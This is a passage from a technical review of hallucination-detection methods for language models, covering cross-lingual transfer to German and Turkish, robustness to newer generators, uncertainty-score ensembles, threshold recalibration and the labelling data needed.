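| Chinese | 31.1 | 38.2 | +7.1 |
| Czech | 31.4 | 42.1 | +10.7 |
| English | 58.5 | 58.0 | −0.5 |
| Finnish | 61.7 | 51.7 | −10.0 |
| French | 53.5 | 59.5 | +6.0 |
| German | 38.4 | 64.1 | +25.7 |
| Hindi | 62.9 | 71.7 | +8.8 |
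| Italian | 61.3 | 72.6 | +11.3 |
| Persian | 49.6 | 69.0 | +19.4 |
| Spanish | 31.3 | 45.3 | +14.0 |
| Swedish | 33.6 | 49.5 | +15.9 |
| Average | 46.5 | 57.2 | +10.7 |

German, which has the fewest training answers, again gained the most. Arabic and Persian gained almost as much, although few or none of the other languages share their script. Some of what the encoder learns about comparing an answer with a passage therefore seems not to depend on the words themselves. Finnish is the only clear exception, but its AP fell by only three points while its IoU fell by ten, so a badly placed threshold may have caused much of the loss.

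The joint model had seen training examples in all 14 languages, so this experiment doesn't show how it would perform in a language with no training examples. Ivanov and colleagues may have tested this. They report scores for a Qwen3.5-2B trained on ToolHACE on a test labelled "RU", which they don't describe but is presumably a Russian translation. Span F1 was 73.8, five points lower than on the usual test, but average response-level F1 fell from 95.4 to 46.6. The span scores cover only answers whose error type the model identified correctly. Most likely, the detector still marked the right words when it recognized an error but often misjudged whether there was one.

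### Reference-free detection in German

*anHalten* (Herrlein, Hung and Glavaš, 2024) extends HaDes, the English dataset of replaced words, to German. The German examples are parallel to the English ones, so a difference in scores between the two languages can't come from different passages. Herrlein and colleagues describe it as the first work on cross-lingual transfer for token-level hallucination detection without a source.

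Few-shot transfer, in which a detector trained on English also gets a small number of labelled German examples, worked best in most of the setups tested. This is encouraging because reference-free detection depends heavily on pretraining, which may have covered less German than English text. As in HaDes, however, the errors are replaced words rather than a generator's own mistakes.

### Translating the training data into Turkish

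Developers can also translate an existing dataset, but token-level work requires transferring the labels too. Ebing and Glavaš call this step label projection in *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details*. A program has to map each original token's label to its counterpart in the translation, which is difficult because the translation may have a different word order or express two words as one.

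Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues (2025) translated RAGTruth into Turkish for *Turk-LettuceDetect*, using tags to carry the labels over. They put the tags around the hallucinated spans and told Gemma 3 27B to translate the text inside them and keep the number of tags the same. Translating the dataset took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, and training each detector took another two. Having the right number of tags doesn't guarantee that each pair encloses the right Turkish words, so some labels may be misplaced.

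Three encoders were trained with LettuceDetect's method: a ModernBERT adapted to Turkish, the Turkish embedding model TurkEmbed4STS, and the multilingual EuroBERT. The scores are token-level macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens.

| Encoder | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (Turkish) | 0.759 | 0.739 | 0.601 | 0.727 |
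| TurkEmbed4STS | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.586 | 0.713 |
| EuroBERT | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.577 | 0.716 |

Macro F1 overstates how well these detectors find hallucinated tokens. Non-hallucinated tokens are so common that a detector that flags nothing gets an F1 of about 0.98 on them, and so a macro F1 of 0.49. Working backwards from the macro F1 scores, the best encoder's F1 on hallucinated tokens is probably about 0.48 overall and just over 0.2 for summaries. LettuceDetect-base had a character-level F1 of 0.55 in English, so translation seems to reduce accuracy somewhat but still leave a usable detector for question answering and business overviews.

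The choice of encoder made almost no difference overall, and the multilingual EuroBERT was within about one point of the Turkish ModernBERT. Taş and colleagues also tested on answers translated from English, which were written by generators from 2023. These scores don't cover errors that a model may make only when it writes directly in Turkish, such as confusing Turkish names or getting a suffix wrong.

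### Do detectors trained on 2023 models work on newer ones?

Most of the evidence on how well detectors trained on RAGTruth work on text from 2026 generators is indirect. For example, LettuceDetect-large performed worse on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on text from the open models that produced most of the hallucinations in its training data.

Shen offers a possible reason, though the study uses graphs rather than a trained encoder. It builds a graph for each RAGTruth answer, linking a sentence of the answer to a retrieved passage if their vectors are similar enough, and scores the answer by how well its sentences are connected to the passages. Sound answers should score higher than hallucinated ones, and they did for all three Llama 2 models, but the hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard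 got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages.

If stronger generators make errors in wording taken from the source, a detector that has learned to flag text unlike the source will miss them. But Shen's evidence for this is weak, because the differences in score were small, AUROC for the Llama models was only 0.49 to 0.54, and GPT-4's test answers probably include only about six hallucinated ones. An encoder also compares individual words in context, so it can do more than measure overall similarity.

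A broader study, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six sets of hallucination metrics on the output of 37 language models from five families. The metrics often disagreed with human judgement and did not improve consistently as models grew. Evaluation by GPT-4 gave the best results overall.

Ivanov and colleagues collected answers from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both released in 2026. These answers could provide a more direct test of detectors on new generators, but the paper reports the types of error they contain without giving separate detection scores. TRIVIA+ is newer than RAGTruth, but its generators are Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024.

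Stronger generators also make fewer errors, so a larger share of a detector's warnings are false alarms. If a detector flagged 70% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, 88% of its warnings would be correct for Llama 2 7B's question-answering responses in RAGTruth, but only 24% for GPT-4's.

### How well uncertainty-based methods transfer

An uncertainty score has few or no trained parameters, so it has less opportunity to learn the habits of one dataset. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested how well combinations of such scores hold up on new data. Their method computes between 8 and 17 scores $s_1,\ldots,s_K$ for an answer, including token probabilities, agreement between ten sampled answers, and the model's own rating of its answer. A small classifier then combines them. In the logistic regression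 version, the combined score is

$$f(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+\cdots+w_Ks_K)}}$$

so training has to find at most 18 numbers, compared with hundreds of millions in an encoder. The classifier scores whole answers, or single claims in long texts, and has no source to check them against. It doesn't mark tokens.

The generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chauhan and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another from the same subject area, such as two collections of mathematical problems, or facts about rivers and facts about edible mushrooms. The combined score had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 23 of 28 tests and tied with it in two. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a classifier trained on the test dataset itself.

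Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using the test data, which a developer could not do, and this makes the comparison stricter on the combination. But they also picked the best of four ways of combining the scores separately for each test, which favours the combination. The tests involve only a mild shift. The researchers did not try moving from mathematics to factual questions or from one generator to another, and they warn that the losses there may be substantially larger.

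Their other results suggest that changing the generator could seriously weaken scores based on token probabilities. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best such score from a single answer had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o but only 0.54, close to chance, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores based on agreement between samples reached 0.84 and 0.85. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept relying on token probabilities would lose almost all ability to detect errors, whereas a consistency check would still work. Combinations of scores that used no token probabilities beat the best single token-probability score in 19 of 20 tests, so detection doesn't require access to a closed model's token probabilities.

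Detectors that use a model's internal signals can also fail on new material. ReDeEP, an attention-based method, had an F1 of 0.61 to 0.63 on RAGTruth but 0.53 on TRIVIA+, where flagging every answer would give about 0.52. It could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their sources were too long.

### Recalibrating the threshold

The cheapest adjustment, for encoders and uncertainty scores alike, is to move the threshold. It helps when a detector still ranks tokens well but marks too many or too few. If only the share of hallucinated tokens has changed, from $\pi$ in training to $\pi'$ in the new data, the odds implied by an encoder's probabilities are too high by a factor of

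$$r=\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

and a token is more likely hallucinated than not when its probability exceeds $r/(1+r)$. Suppose 8% of tokens were hallucinated in training and 1% are now. Then $r$ is 8.6, and the threshold should rise from 0.5 to about 0.9. This requires only an estimate of the new share, but it assumes that the probabilities were accurate to begin with and that the errors themselves look the same.

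Developers need a small labelled sample from the new setting to tell whether poor performance comes from the threshold or from the ranking of tokens, which a new threshold can't fix. If average precision (AP) is well above the share of hallucinated text but IoU or F1 is low, the threshold is worth adjusting first.

### Adding labels from the new setting

Often, 100 to 200 labelled answers are enough to combine uncertainty scores. Chauhan and colleagues found that logistic regression and weighted averages usually stopped improving in that range, while methods based on decision trees needed 300 to 500. The same labels can also be used to turn the combined score into a well-calibrated probability, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

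An encoder generally needs thousands of labelled answers to learn the task from scratch, but the few-shot results in German suggest that it needs fewer if it has already been trained on a related version. ToolHACE's training set has 37,135 examples, and Ivanov and colleagues do not report how much of the 20-point gain over LettuceDetect-large they would have achieved with a smaller sample.

A language model can label training data more cheaply than people can. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a prompted model's labels for TRIVIA+ were right for 74.9% of answers, yet training Mistral 7B on them instead of human labels lowered its F1 only from 0.663 to 0.643. Using such labels for testing is riskier because they can inflate scores. A prompted detector given a few examples had an F1 of 0.929 against the model's labels but 0.692 against human labels. Mistral trained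 on human labels also scored 4.5 points higher against the model's labels than against human ones. A small human-labelled test set is therefore a better use of annotators' time than a slightly larger training set.

### Mixing datasets

Combining existing training datasets requires no new labels, but the results are mixed. Adding RAGTruth to PsiloQA raised mmBERT's AP on HalluEntity by seven points but lowered its IoU by five, so the ranking improved while the marked spans got worse. Rykov and colleagues did not retune the threshold for that test, and doing so might have recovered the lost IoU. On English Mu-SHROOM, which PsiloQA already matched closely, adding RAGTruth lowered both scores by about three points.

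Training on a mix of datasets helps most when one of them resembles the new material. Kovács and colleagues trained an mmBERT detector on code, tool output, RAGTruth and PsiloQA. Compared with the original LettuceDetect-large, it gained far more on code than it lost on RAGTruth's prose.
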